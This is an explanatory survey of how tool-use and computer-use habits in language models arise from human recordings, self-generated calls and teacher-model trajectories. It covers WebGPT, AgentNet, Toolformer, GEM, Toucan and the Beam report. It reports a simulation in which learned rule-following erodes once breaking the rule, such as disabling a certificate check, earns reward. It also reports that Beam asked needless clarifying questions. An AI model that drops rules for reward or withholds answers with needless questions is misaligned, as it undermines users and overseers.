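The historical example of web search is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-based browser. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, collected 6,209 demonstrations of people researching questions, most of them taken from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes on average. The recorded actions were searching, following a link, finding text on a page, scrolling, going back or to the top, quoting a passage, and ending the session.

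The contractors worked in a graphical version of the browser, while the model received the same page as text. It also received a written summary of its past actions, because it had no other record of them. Fifty-six contractors produced the demonstrations and the later ratings. Five of them produced about half of that data, so a model trained to imitate the demonstrations could have picked up the quirks of a few people.

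Other patterns came from the set-up. The contractors could scroll only one step at a time, but the researchers merged repeated scrolls into single commands of up to three steps. If the clone scrolled three steps at once, it was copying these merged commands. The browser also removed all links to Reddit and Quora, so the lack of visits to those sites doesn't show a preference.

Nakano and colleagues then used human judgement to improve on the clone. People compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The researchers used it in two ways:

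- In best-of-64 selection, the clone makes 64 attempts at a question and the reward model picks one.
- In reinforcement learning, the reward model's score becomes the reward, with a penalty for drifting from the clone.

With the largest model, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the clone 68% of the time, and they preferred the answer from reinforcement learning to the clone's 58% of the time. They also preferred best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own in 56% of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues point out that imitation alone shouldn't be expected to exceed 50%.

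Best-of-64 selection doesn't change the clone. The gain came from variation the clone already had, so a model can outperform the people it copied while keeping every habit it copied. It's unclear how much of the gain came from better searching. Writing the answer accounted for slightly more of the variation in the reward model's scores than browsing did.

Reinforcement learning could have changed the clone's habits. The researchers stopped training the largest model when it had drifted from the clone by about 12 nats per attempt (nats measure how far two sets of probabilities differ). Reversing a single two-way choice, from 90:10 to 10:90, adds about 1.8 nats, so the drift was large enough to include several reversals in each attempt. But the published comparisons are of answers, so they don't show whether any such reversal happened.

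The same limitation applies to the two search habits that people most often expect models to inherit, short keyword queries and opening the top result. WebGPT plausibly copied them from its demonstrators, who used an ordinary search engine (Bing), but its evaluations measure the quality of answers, not the length of queries or which results the model opened. A model may also open the top result because doing so works, since search engines try to put the best page first. Shuffling the results would help separate these explanations, because a model with a habit tied to position would still open whatever came first instead of choosing the best page by its content.

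### From web pages to whole desktops

Early recordings of other computer work covered narrow settings. *Mind2Web* (2023) is a dataset of over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, according to *Synapse* (2023). Web pages can contain thousands of elements, so the *Mind2Web* agent used a small model to shortlist elements and a larger one to choose an element from the shortlist and an action to take on it. The agent could only click, select and type, so it had to rely on clicks where a person might use a keyboard shortcut.

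*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) addressed the cost of recordings, using the game Minecraft. A model trained on about $2,000 worth of contractors' recordings could infer the keys and mouse movements used in unlabelled online videos, which made a huge amount of that video usable for cloning. The paper presents cloned behaviour as a good starting point for exploration in reinforcement learning and suggests computer use as another domain for the method.

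For desktop work, Wang and colleagues released AgentNet, a set of 22,625 recorded tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, covering more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The average task has 18.6 steps. A program on each annotator's own computer recorded the screen, the mouse, the keyboard and a structured description of the interface. Annotation took six months and cost about $20,000.

A raw recording of one task can contain thousands of tiny events, so the researchers cleaned it in three steps:

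1. They merged events into meaningful actions. A mouse path that ends in a click becomes one click, a run of key presses becomes typed text, and Ctrl plus C becomes one shortcut.
2. They paired each click with a screenshot from before the mouse started moving. At the moment of the click, the pointer is already over the right button, which would give the answer away.
3. They added an action that ends the task, since people simply stop.

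A model trained on the cleaned actions alone solved only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. The recordings contained no reasons for the actions, so Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet add them afterwards, working in three roles. A "reflector" compared the screenshots before and after each action and flagged wrong or redundant steps. A "generator" wrote the reasoning that leads to the recorded action, and a "summarizer" made the annotator's vague goal precise. With this text and other changes to the training data and inputs, a model trained on about 27,000 trajectories solved 18.5%.

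The generator could see the action it was explaining, including a red marker on the spot where the person clicked. Its text is therefore a plausible justification, not the person's actual reason. The finished agent clicks where people clicked but reasons the way Claude writes, so a habit such as checking the last step before planning the next could come from Claude alone. (Trajectories written entirely by models are the subject of a later section.)

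*UI-TARS* (2025), another project on computer-use agents, also adds deliberate reasoning to its action data. It is less clear whether the agent should write out such reasoning while it works. Wang and colleagues note that UI-TARS and an earlier project got better results from agents that gave only the action. Their own agent did better with reasoning, scoring 18.5% compared with 16.9% without it. They credit the higher quality of their reasoning text for this improvement, but the gap between the two scores is small enough to be chance.

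A 2026 successor, the VideoCUA part of *CUA-Suite*, keeps more of the original recording. It has about 10,000 tasks performed by experts in 87 professional desktop applications, with 55 hours of continuous video (about 20 seconds per task) and several layers of added reasoning. The video preserves mouse paths and pauses, which AgentNet's cleaning removes. The dataset also fits AgentNet's training format, but a developer who converts it to screenshots and single actions will lose the mouse paths and pauses.

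### Clicks, shortcuts and waiting

Wang and colleagues counted the actions in 41,428 tasks, a larger set than the one they released:

| Share of recorded actions | Windows | macOS | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 60.0% | 57.2% | 63.6% |
| Typed text | 7.9% | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| Single key presses | 5.3% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Keyboard shortcuts | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The recordings contain between 23 and 40 clicks for every keyboard shortcut, depending on the system. This ratio doesn't by itself show that the annotators preferred the mouse, because many clicks have no equivalent shortcut and one shortcut can replace several clicks. A measure of preference would count only the moments when both would have worked.

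The recordings may still underuse shortcuts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may not have known the most efficient method, such as a shortcut or a script. The collection rules may also have reduced shortcut use. Annotators had to submit tasks with more than 15 steps, and the researchers rejected any with fewer than five, so the dataset excluded tasks that a single shortcut could finish.

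The trained agents may have copied a preference for the mouse, but this is mostly conjecture. The only relevant observation comes from a task to reopen the last closed browser tab. The agent sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, which takes one step, and sometimes used the history menu, which takes many. An agent trained to imitate people with mixed habits would behave this way, but this is an anecdote about one task.

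A benchmark by Wang and colleagues could provide a better test. It uses 100 of the recorded tasks and marks several acceptable actions for each step. Their 32-billion-parameter agent chose an acceptable action 79.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the model they had started from. The gain could come from copied preferences, but it could also come from more accurate clicking, since the training included a lot of data on locating buttons. Counting how often each model chose a click over a shortcut when both were acceptable would show whether the recordings had changed its preference.

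There is slightly better evidence that agents learn redundant clicks from recordings. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a web agent trained on recorded workflows that clicks a text field before typing into it. The Mind2Web benchmark counts that click as a mistake because its correct action is to type immediately. The agent seems to have copied the click from its training data, but the paper presents the mismatch as a limitation of the benchmark and doesn't report how often it happens. The click may also have more to do with recording software than with people. People usually have to click a field before typing into it, and a dataset can store that click as a separate step or as part of the typing.

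AgentNet's cleaning should weaken such habits, because the model doesn't train on steps that the reflector flags as redundant. A long route through the menus could still get through the filter, because every click along it has an effect.

Waiting is almost bound to be missing from this data, because people wait for a page to load by doing nothing, and the cleaning keeps only what they did. The agent's list of actions includes waiting a few seconds, but the other action types add up to 100% of the full count. As with the command-line tutorials discussed earlier, a model that learned only from this data would have no examples of when to wait.

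### Mistakes that the person never made

The classic weakness of behavioural cloning is that the model learns what to do only in situations that people reached in the recordings. If the model opens a settings page that no annotator opened, it has no example of how to get back. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, which can take it even further from the situations it learned from.

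Small error rates add up quickly even without that second effect. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake finishes a 19-step task 38% of the time. If it could recover from half its mistakes, it would finish 62% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found signs of this fragility when they ran a 7-billion-parameter agent 16 times on each OSWorld task. Because the agent always chose its most probable output, the runs differed at the start only in trivial details such as the system date. The agent solved 20.1% of tasks in a single run but 38.6% at least once in 16 runs, so these details often decided whether it succeeded.

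Allowing more than 50 steps didn't help much either. The largest agent, with 72 billion parameters, solved 39.0% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 44.9% with 50 and 45.0% with 100. With the 100-step limit, its failed attempts averaged about 41 steps and its successful ones about 17. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to most tasks needing fewer than 50 steps, and partly to agents looping or failing to notice their mistakes. Claude 4 Sonnet didn't improve from 50 to 100 steps either, so a plateau isn't a reliable sign of cloning.

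One remedy is to keep people's mistakes in the data. Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless demonstrations, which contain no examples of recovering from an error. Suppose an annotator wants a table in a slide, inserts a chart by accident, undoes it and then inserts the table. In AgentNet, the reflector flags the accidental chart, and training skips that step so that the model doesn't learn to make the mistake. The model still trains on the next step, undoing the chart, with added reasoning that identifies the error.

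Wang and colleagues compared this reflective reasoning with a shorter style from earlier work. Success on OSWorld was 11.5% with the shorter style and 15.3% with the reflective one, and they think better self-correction explains the gain. The difference is about 14 of 369 tasks, and they describe the benchmark's results as highly variable. The higher success rate also isn't direct evidence that the agent corrected more of its mistakes.

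People also make different mistakes from models. A person might click the wrong one of two neighbouring buttons, but is unlikely to click a button that doesn't exist. Developers have to let models act to collect the errors that models make. UI-TARS has a training stage for learning from prior experience, and the 72-billion-parameter OpenCUA agent trained on 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 model and a helper model produced in a live system, as well as on human recordings.

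### A simulation of task-only training after human feedback

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) used simulated learners to study whether conduct learned from people would survive later training that rewards only finishing the task. Most of the learners were small neural networks, none was a language model, and no real people took part.

Each situation consists of two numbers, which represent how much is at stake in completing a task and in following a rule. The learner either completes the task or follows the rule. In the first phase, a formula that stands in for human judgement determines how often each action earns a reward. In 60 of the 144 situations, completing the task never earns a reward. After about 139 exposures to each situation, the learner has about 21 more in a "sandbox", where completing the task always earns the reward.

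Some networks predict which action the environment will reward, while others learn to repeat their own rewarded actions. The networks also differ in memory. Those with full replay keep training on samples from their whole history, and those without it train only on the newest observation. The table covers the 60 situations where completing the task had never earned a reward in the first phase.

| What the network learns | Replay | Chance of breaking the rule in the sandbox |
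|---|---|---|
| To predict the rewarded action | Full | 0.12 after 21 exposures |
| To predict the rewarded action | None | Above 0.97 after 3.5 exposures |
| To repeat its own rewarded actions | Full | Practically 0 after 21 exposures |
| To repeat its own rewarded actions | None | 1.0 after 10 exposures |

The learned behavior disappeared almost immediately without replay, whatever the training target. Replay made it last, but how strict it was depended on the target. A network that predicts rewards estimates how often each action earns one, so sandbox experience gradually raises its estimate for completing the task. If the network is instead trained to repeat its own successes, it settles on one action and keeps taking it.

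The first row closely follows a simple counting rule. A learner that has seen *h* human rewards for following the rule, and then *n* sandbox rewards for breaking it, breaks it with probability

(1 + *n*) / (2 + *h* + *n*)

For *h* = 139 and *n* = 21, this gives 0.14. A habit can remain dominant long after the first exceptions appear. After 100 human exposures, it takes 100 sandbox exposures before the learner breaks the rule half the time, but an observer who checks one decision per exposure is more likely than not to see a violation within the first 12.

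Replay protects the conduct by continuing the original training. At the end of the sandbox phase, about 87% of the history that a full-replay network samples from still comes from the human phase. The result is therefore better evidence for mixing old examples into later training than for habits lasting without them. Replay also preserves unwanted habits. When the sandbox came first, the reward-predicting network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of human feedback. Without replay, the rate fell below 10% within about 30 rounds.

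For tool-use habits, the biggest difference is that the sandbox rewards the opposite of the learned behavior. An agent that prefers `grep` to an equally good search tool isn't rewarded for switching, so the rapid losses in the table don't imply that it would lose that preference. The simulation is closer to cases where the careful action loses the reward, such as asking the user for a certificate instead of switching off the certificate check.

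Brennan and colleagues leave open whether language models behave like their networks. They expect that a stronger penalty for drifting from the human-trained model, like the one in WebGPT's reinforcement learning, would also slow the loss. They propose testing both the penalty and replay on an open-weight language model, but have not yet run the experiment.

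## Toolformer: tool calls a model inserts and filters for itself

To avoid the cost of human recordings, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta had a model write its own examples of tool use in *Toolformer* (2023). The model inserted tool calls into ordinary web text and kept the ones that helped it predict the words that followed. *Toolformer* was the first paper to set out this idea in full, although an earlier system called TALM had used a similar method when fine-tuning for particular tasks. Toolformer's model is tiny by current standards, and developers have since moved to other ways of teaching tool use. But the paper shows that next-token training can create a tool-use habit without human recordings or any reward for finishing a task.

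### How the model makes its own training data

The researchers started with GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, and part of CCNet, a collection of web pages. They gave the model five tools: a question-answering system, a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator into English, and a calendar that returns the date. All five return text and have no other effect.

1. **Propose calls.** For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt with a few example sentences, each with a call just before the words it helps with. GPT-J then adds calls to a web text in the same style. By default, it tries at most five positions per text, and only where it gives the start of a call a probability above 5%. It writes up to five calls at each position.
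2. **Run them.** A program executes every call and stores the result.
3. **Filter them.** A call survives only if the call and its result together make the next words much easier to predict.
4. **Fine-tune.** The researchers put the surviving calls and their results back into the web texts and train GPT-J on them with the ordinary next-token objective.

The filter uses a weighted version of the usual loss. For a call at position *i* in a text of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

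*L*(*z*) = −Σ *w*ⱼ₋ᵢ log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁)

where the sum runs from *j* = *i* to *n*, and *z* is extra text that the model sees before the web text. The weights are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the first five tokens from position *i*, and 0 for all later ones. The researchers compute this loss with three versions of *z* and compare

*L*⁺ = *L*(call with its result)

*L*⁻ = the smaller of *L*(nothing) and *L*(call without its result)

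Toolformer keeps the call if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ is at least a threshold τ. The threshold is 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which would otherwise have had very few examples. A threshold of 1.0 is demanding because a result that helps with only the next token has to make that token about 20 times as likely (a third of ln 20 is about 1).

### The filter applied to one sentence

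Suppose the model proposes two questions just before "1932" in the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 after years of work". The loss values in this table are invented.

| | "When did the bridge open?" → 1932 | "Did the bridge open in 1932?" → Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with no call | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Loss with the call but no result | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Loss with the call and its result | 0.4 | 0.5 |
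| *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ | 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Decision at τ = 1.0 | Keep | Reject |

The question "Did the bridge open in 1932?" makes the year easy to predict only because it contains the year. The model can write such a question because it sees the whole text while proposing calls. It won't see the text in advance when it writes something new, so training on the question would teach it nothing useful. The comparison with a call that has no result is meant to catch such questions.

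The scores that Schick and colleagues list are mostly sensible. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, scored 2.08. In a sentence about 85 patients (23%), the model had the calculator divide 85 by 23, which scored −0.02. But in an advertisement for a "fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned an article about a song called "Fast Train". This useless result still scored 0.92, just below the usual threshold.

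### Results against larger models

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests. The second column shows GPT-J after fine-tuning on CCNet text without calls, and the third shows Toolformer with its calls blocked.

| Test | GPT-J, no calls in training | Toolformer, calls blocked | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
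| Maths word problems (ASDiv) | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| General questions (WebQS) | 18.4 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| General questions (TriviaQA) | 45.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 2.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

Toolformer, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned to use tools, beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, on facts and arithmetic. It lost to GPT-3 on general questions, which Schick and colleagues attribute to its simple search engine and its inability to rephrase a failed query. The comparison on dates favors Toolformer, because the questions depend on today's date and GPT-3 had no calendar. The translator helped on questions in other languages, but Toolformer didn't consistently beat the original GPT-J, mainly because fine-tuning on CCNet had made it worse in some languages.

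Most of the improvement disappears when the calls are blocked, so it comes from using the tools. A small gain in arithmetic remains, perhaps because the model had trained on many worked calculations.

The researchers also applied the method to four smaller models from the GPT-2 family, using three of the tools. Models below about 775 million parameters did no better with tools than without, except with Wikipedia search, which may be easier to use. Larger models were better both at answering without tools and at using them, so GPT-J still did much better with tools than without.

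### A habit of looking up the next words

Fine-tuning on the filtered calls trains a model to call a tool wherever the result would help predict the next few words. Afterward, the opening bracket that starts a call was often among the model's likeliest next tokens without being the likeliest. When the model always wrote its likeliest token, it made a call on 40.3% of the T-REx facts and only 8.5% of the WebQS questions. The researchers therefore had the model start a call whenever the bracket was among its ten likeliest tokens, which raised the rates to 98.1% and 100%. On WebQS, using the top three tokens was enough to reach 99.3%.

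Training had made a tool call one of the likeliest next steps almost everywhere, though often not the likeliest, and a setting outside the model then made the model call tools almost every time. We'd expect this from frequency matching, since even an annotated text has no call at most positions. The 98.1% is also weak evidence of which tool the model prefers. Nearly all of those calls went to the question-answering system, but the researchers had switched off Wikipedia search for that test.

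Under the stricter rule, the model tended to make calls on the facts it was less likely to get right unaided. With calls blocked, it scored 34.9% over all the T-REx facts. It scored 44.3% on the facts where it made no call, so it would have scored only about 21% unaided on the facts where it did make one. With the call, it scored 53.0% on those facts.

When a model completes a factual sentence, predicting the next words is almost the same as being right, but in an agent's work a correct tool result can make the next words harder to predict. Suppose the filter were applied to a developer's note that reads "I fixed `parse_date` and all the tests pass", with a test run inserted after "and". If the run returns "12 passed", the rest of the note becomes easier to predict, so the filter keeps the call. The filter discards the call if the run returns "1 failed", because the rest of the note becomes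 harder to predict, even though this is the result the developer most needs to see. Outcome-only reinforcement learning could reinforce the failed test run, provided the agent went on to fix the bug.

Reading a configuration file may prevent a mistake twenty steps later, but the filter doesn't count that benefit because it only measures a call's effect on the next five tokens. It would also rarely keep actions such as `git commit`, because they matter for what they change and their output does little to help predict the text that follows. A model trained this way could learn to look things up but would learn hardly anything about editing, committing or cleaning up.

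### Single calls that cost nothing

Toolformer can't chain tools, because the model generated each training call separately and so never saw one call use another's output. One of the tests asks for facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. It would be best to get the date from the calendar and then ask about that date, but the model used the calendar for only 0.2% of these questions. The researchers also allowed only one call per answer, to stop the model from calling tools in a loop, so it couldn't have chained calls here even if it had learned how.

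Schick and colleagues also found that small changes in wording often altered whether the model made a call. The method uses text inefficiently, with more than a million documents yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls. The filter also ignores the resources each call uses, so a slow search that barely passes the threshold counts as much as an instant one. Later methods can penalize calls directly. In *Tool-R0* (2026), for example, a model still trains itself, with one copy generating tasks and another solving them, but the solver's reward includes a penalty for extra calls.

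### What replaced the loss filter

Later work still scores insertions by how much they help a model predict real text, but mainly to train reasoning, with thoughts inserted instead of tool calls. *RLP* (2025) has a model write a short thought before the next token of an ordinary text, and uses the resulting gain in that token's log-probability as a reinforcement-learning reward. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives a reward only if the model's prediction after the thought matches the actual token.

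*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how developers turned to synthetic conversations for tool use, which they filter by format, by execution or by a language-model judge. Toolformer's filter doesn't work on such data because it needs text written independently of the call, and in a synthetic conversation a model writes everything, including what comes after the call.

A newer approach goes back to existing text but rewrites it much more heavily. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, start from the observation that web pages often describe procedures in several steps, such as how to claim back a hospital bill. In a sample of about 250,000 passages, they found such procedures in around 14%. Their method, GEM, turns a passage into a trajectory as follows:

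1. A model discards passages without a multi-step procedure.
2. It lists the steps, their order and any rules, and invents a tool for each step, with named arguments.
3. A stronger model, GLM-4.6, writes a whole conversation in one go, including the user's requests, the agent's calls and the tools' replies.
4. The conversation goes through a rewrite that adds more tools, vaguer requests and longer chains of calls.

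In one example, a passage about photo editing became a conversation in which the user forgets to say which image to edit and then asks for a font size outside the permitted range of 8 to 96 points. The agent asks for the image, refuses the font size and suggests an allowed one, and later tries another printer when one fails.

A rule-based check then confirms that each call uses an existing tool with the right arguments, and a language-model judge looks for argument values that the agent made up instead of taking them from the conversation. Neither check tests whether a call was useful, so a pointless call with correct arguments passes both. Toolformer's loss filter would usually have rejected it. GEM's trajectories average 16.3 tool calls, compared with 4.3 in the earlier APIGen-MT dataset, so they might also teach a model to make more calls than it needs. Xu and colleagues don't test for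 this.

GLM-4.6 generates the tool replies in GEM's trajectories, so no tool actually runs, although *ASTRA* (2026) describes the trajectories as executable. Training on them therefore exposes an agent only to GLM-4.6's predictions of how tools behave.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 10,000 of these trajectories and tested them on 800 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard:

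| Model | Before fine-tuning | GEM without the rewrite | Full GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.00% | 26.00% | 30.25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.35% | 32.50% | 44.88% |

The larger model scored higher than GPT-4.1's 38.88%. It also improved on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, although GEM generated no data from either setting. Leaving out the judge lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by about 3 points and the larger model's by less than 1, but differences that small could be due to chance.

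It is less clear how much the web text contributed. For the larger model, three quarters of the gain came from the rewrite, which makes the conversations harder. Comparisons with other datasets don't settle this, because those datasets differ from GEM in size and method as well as source. A cleaner test would be to have GLM-4.6 write equally complex conversations without starting from web text.

Xu and colleagues present such text as a source of authentic human problem-solving. That description fits the steps and their order, but not how the agent interacts with users and handles errors. The prompt for GLM-4.6 encourages clarifying questions, refusals and recovery from errors. An agent that learns to ask for a missing file name is therefore copying GLM-4.6 and that prompt, and may not be copying anything in the original page.

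Models pick up incidental patterns from synthetic text. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes adding machine-written answers to pretraining. Many of these answers gave people's birth dates when the question asked only for their age, and the trained model did the same. After the developers rewrote the answers in more varied styles, the pattern no longer appeared in the examples they checked. GEM's conversations could likewise pass on GLM-4.6's calling patterns.

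Other developers now use documents in mid-training for tool use. *MidTool* generates tool-use questions and trajectories from web pages, PDFs and code, then filters them with parsing and quality checks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) uses documents to widen the range of tasks, but has an agent carry out each task and keeps the valid and complete trajectories. The documents therefore influence which tasks the agent does, while the model running the agent determines how it does them. *IQuest-Q1* still uses prediction loss, but only to evaluate the model during training, by measuring how well it predicts trajectories from competent agents.

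## Synthetic function-calling data and trajectories from a teacher model

In GEM, a stronger model generated the agent's behavior in each conversation, and most tool-use data for SFT now depends on such a teacher. Xu and colleagues also propose fine-tuning another model on GEM's output so that it can turn text into trajectories more cheaply. A student trained on those trajectories would be imitating the original teacher indirectly, through the fine-tuned model.

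### How developers make a function-calling example

A function-calling example consists of a list of tools, a user's request, and a record of the calls, the replies and the final answer. A different group, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, made 1.5 million of them in five steps:

1. **Collect tools.** They started with about 2,800 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside services. They dropped servers that they couldn't reach remotely or that required an account or key, and then those whose tools failed a trial. This left 495 servers with more than 2,000 tools.
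2. **Write requests.** Five open-weight models read the tool descriptions and wrote requests that need between one and three of the tools. The prompt for single-tool requests tells the model to be specific enough to justify a call and to leave out the tool's exact name.
3. **Rate the requests.** Another model, Kimi-K2, scored them on qualities such as realism and difficulty.
4. **Solve them.** Three teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B) attempted the requests in two harnesses, using the real tools.
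5. **Check the trajectories.** Rules discard any trajectory that has no tool call, a failed tool reply or a local file path. A program compares the calls with the tools each request was written for, and a language-model judge rates how complete and concise the work is.

In one published example, the user wanted to see a policy document's structure, change every "Q3 2024" to "Q1 2025", and add footnotes to three sections. The request was written for three tools, but the teacher used only one, and the judge gave the trajectory 2 out of 5 for completeness. The researchers would have excluded it from their own SFT experiments, for which they kept only trajectories that used every required tool and scored at least 4.

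Earlier datasets differ mostly in where the tools and their replies come from. ToolLLM (2023) covered more than 16,000 real web services, and APIGen (2024) covered 21 domains with examples designed to be verifiable. The table compares Toucan with ToolACE and APIGen's multi-turn successor, using figures from Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues.

| Dataset | Trajectories | With several user turns | Tools | Tool replies |
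|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE | 11,300 | 509 | Invented | Simulated |
| APIGen-MT | 5,000 | 5,000 | From τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark | Real |
| Toucan | 1,527,259 | 567,262 | From 495 real servers | Real |

*ASTRA*, from 2026, uses a larger pool of 19,036 tool descriptions from 1,585 MCP servers in 41 domains. It mixes real services with emulated ones and drops tools whose definitions don't fit its common format. Real replies matter for tool-use habits because a real tool can return something the teacher didn't expect. But Toucan's filter discards trajectories with failed replies, so models trained on its data see few examples of what to do after a failure.

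### Calling a tool because it is listed

The easiest habit to predict from this process is calling a tool whenever one is available. *ToolLoop* (2026) generates four types of example: one call to the only tool, one call with several tools to choose from, several parallel calls to one tool, and parallel calls across several tools. Every type includes a call, so a model that perfectly matched the frequencies in such data would call a tool for every request.

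In another of Toucan's published trajectories, the user asks what the Ethereum Name Service is and why a transaction might display a name instead of an address. A capable model could answer from memory, but the teacher calls two blockchain tools first. The filter would have discarded the trajectory if the teacher had answered without calling any tools.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard measures this habit with an irrelevance test, which gives the model tools that don't fit the question and counts how often it makes no call. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues ran the test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on successively larger versions of their data. Each row of the table adds one type of data to the row above.

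| Fine-tuning data | Correctly makes no call | τ-bench, shop tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.46% | 44.46% |
| Single-turn requests with suitable tools | 46.88% | 36.95% |
| + requests without a suitable tool | 77.85% | 41.63% |
| + more varied requests | 75.45% | 43.70% |
| + conversations with several user turns | 75.96% | 48.48% |

Training on ordinary tool-use data increased the share of tests in which the model called an unsuitable tool from 32% to 53%. Adding examples in which no listed tool suited the request cut it to 22%. The researchers made these examples by pairing requests written for one server's tools with a list of another server's tools, then keeping only the trajectories with no tool calls. These examples make up 40,000 of the 119,300 in the final training set.

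This is good causal evidence that the data created the habit, since the habit changed with the data in both directions. The researchers report only one result per row, and the amount of data also grows, but the swings are large. The model's overall leaderboard score rose from 57.69% to 60.16% while its irrelevance score fell, so it hadn't simply become worse at using tools.

The leaderboard also has a relevance test, where the model should call a tool, which helps check whether the new examples only taught it to call less. The score was 83.33% before any fine-tuning and stayed at 72.22% from the second row on. All the reported relevance scores are multiples of 1/18, so the test probably has only 18 questions and the drop would be two of them.

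Swapping in another server's tools produces mostly easy cases, such as a question about a film paired with currency tools. *When2Call* (2025) tests harder cases, in which the wrong tool resembles the one the user needs. It reports that models were already starting to saturate the leaderboard's irrelevance test, while even large models still struggled with the new one. It also reports that plain instruction tuning on its data could make models too reluctant to call any tool, so imitating examples can lead to too few calls as well as too many.

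Another remedy is to remove calls that don't help. *OpenVisTool* (2026), which covers tools for working with images, has a smaller model answer each question four times without tool calls and four times with the teacher's recorded calls and their results, then compares the accuracy. This is similar to Toolformer's loss filter, but it scores the final answer instead of the next few words. It should catch pointless calls, but OpenVisTool has already discarded every trajectory without a call, so a student model still gets no examples where answering directly was right.

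### Guessing a missing detail instead of asking

If a user asks "Will it rain tomorrow?" and the weather tool requires a city, the agent should ask which city, or look it up if it has a tool for that. But a teacher model that writes user requests to suit a tool, and is told to be specific, will usually include the city. A student trained on those requests gets few examples with a missing argument, so it learns little about how to handle one.

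Standard filters do little to catch invented argument values. A check on each argument's name and type accepts "London" as a city whether or not the user mentioned London. GEM adds a judge that looks for invented values.

There is less direct evidence for this habit than for over-calling. *When2Call* also tests whether the model picks the right alternative to a call, and reports that this choice is hard for models. The last column of the table above gives indirect evidence from τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer over a conversation and often has to find out what the customer wants before acting. Training on single-turn data lowered the score on shop tasks by 7.5 points, and the final version with longer conversations scored 4 points above the original model.

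That fits the idea that single-turn data teaches a model not to ask for missing details. However, adding the examples that have no suitable tool reversed more than half of the drop in performance, before the model had seen any of Toucan's longer conversations. Some of the drop may therefore have come from calling tools when none was suitable. A solve rate can't distinguish this from a failure to ask. A better test would be to delete one required detail from each request and count how often the model asks for it.

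### How Beam learned to ask too much

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training two separate versions of the open-weight model Beam, one for agentic work and one for helpfulness and safety, and then merging them. The second version trained on tool-use tasks with a simulated user, who in some tasks deliberately withheld information so that the agent could succeed only by asking for it. This training also led Beam to ask questions in conversations where it didn't need to.

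After this training, the model also asked unnecessary follow-up and clarifying questions in ordinary conversations. It had apparently learned to ask questions in general, not just when a required detail was missing.

Reflection AI corrected this by changing the reward. It already had a reward model that compared Beam's answers with another model's, and it multiplied that score by penalties from two new graders. One grader penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. The company set the size of each penalty according to how often the grader's verdicts agreed with people's. It says the penalties worked, but doesn't report how often Beam asked questions before or after.

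It is also unclear whether Beam learned to ask extra questions by copying training examples or from reward. Tool use and collaboration with users made up 17.33% of the example trajectories in this version's supervised fine-tuning, and its reinforcement learning included similar tasks, so asking would have been both demonstrated and rewarded. Testing the model between the two stages would show when the extra questions appeared.

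### Beam's filters and the tools in open datasets

Reflection AI filters SFT trajectories by how the agent works as well as whether it succeeds. Every turn must contain reasoning, and every call must use a known tool, have valid arguments and receive exactly one reply. A judge then checks that the agent followed its instructions, that the facts it reports come from tool outputs, and that its reasoning matches its actions. Another grader rejects trajectories with useless calls, repeated calls or raw tool output pasted into the answer.

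For trajectories from its own tasks, the company also requires full reward and keeps at most three per task. The limit should stop one easily solved task from filling the data with a single approach. Some trajectories from open datasets had no reasoning, so the company added it afterwards. As with the desktop recordings, a student model learns reasons that the original agent may not have had.

These filters remove some bad habits that a check of the final answer would miss, such as calling the same tool twice, but they can't remove a preference that looks reasonable every time it appears. If the teacher always searches the web before opening a file, a grader who sees one trajectory at a time has no reason to reject any of them.

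Reflection AI also sorted the tasks by type of tool and found that the open SFT datasets lean towards consumer tools such as weather, web search, travel and shopping, while its own reinforcement-learning tasks mostly involve databases, finance, customer records and legal work. This may be partly because Toucan's developers excluded servers that need an account, which they acknowledge leaves out widely used services such as Notion and GitHub.

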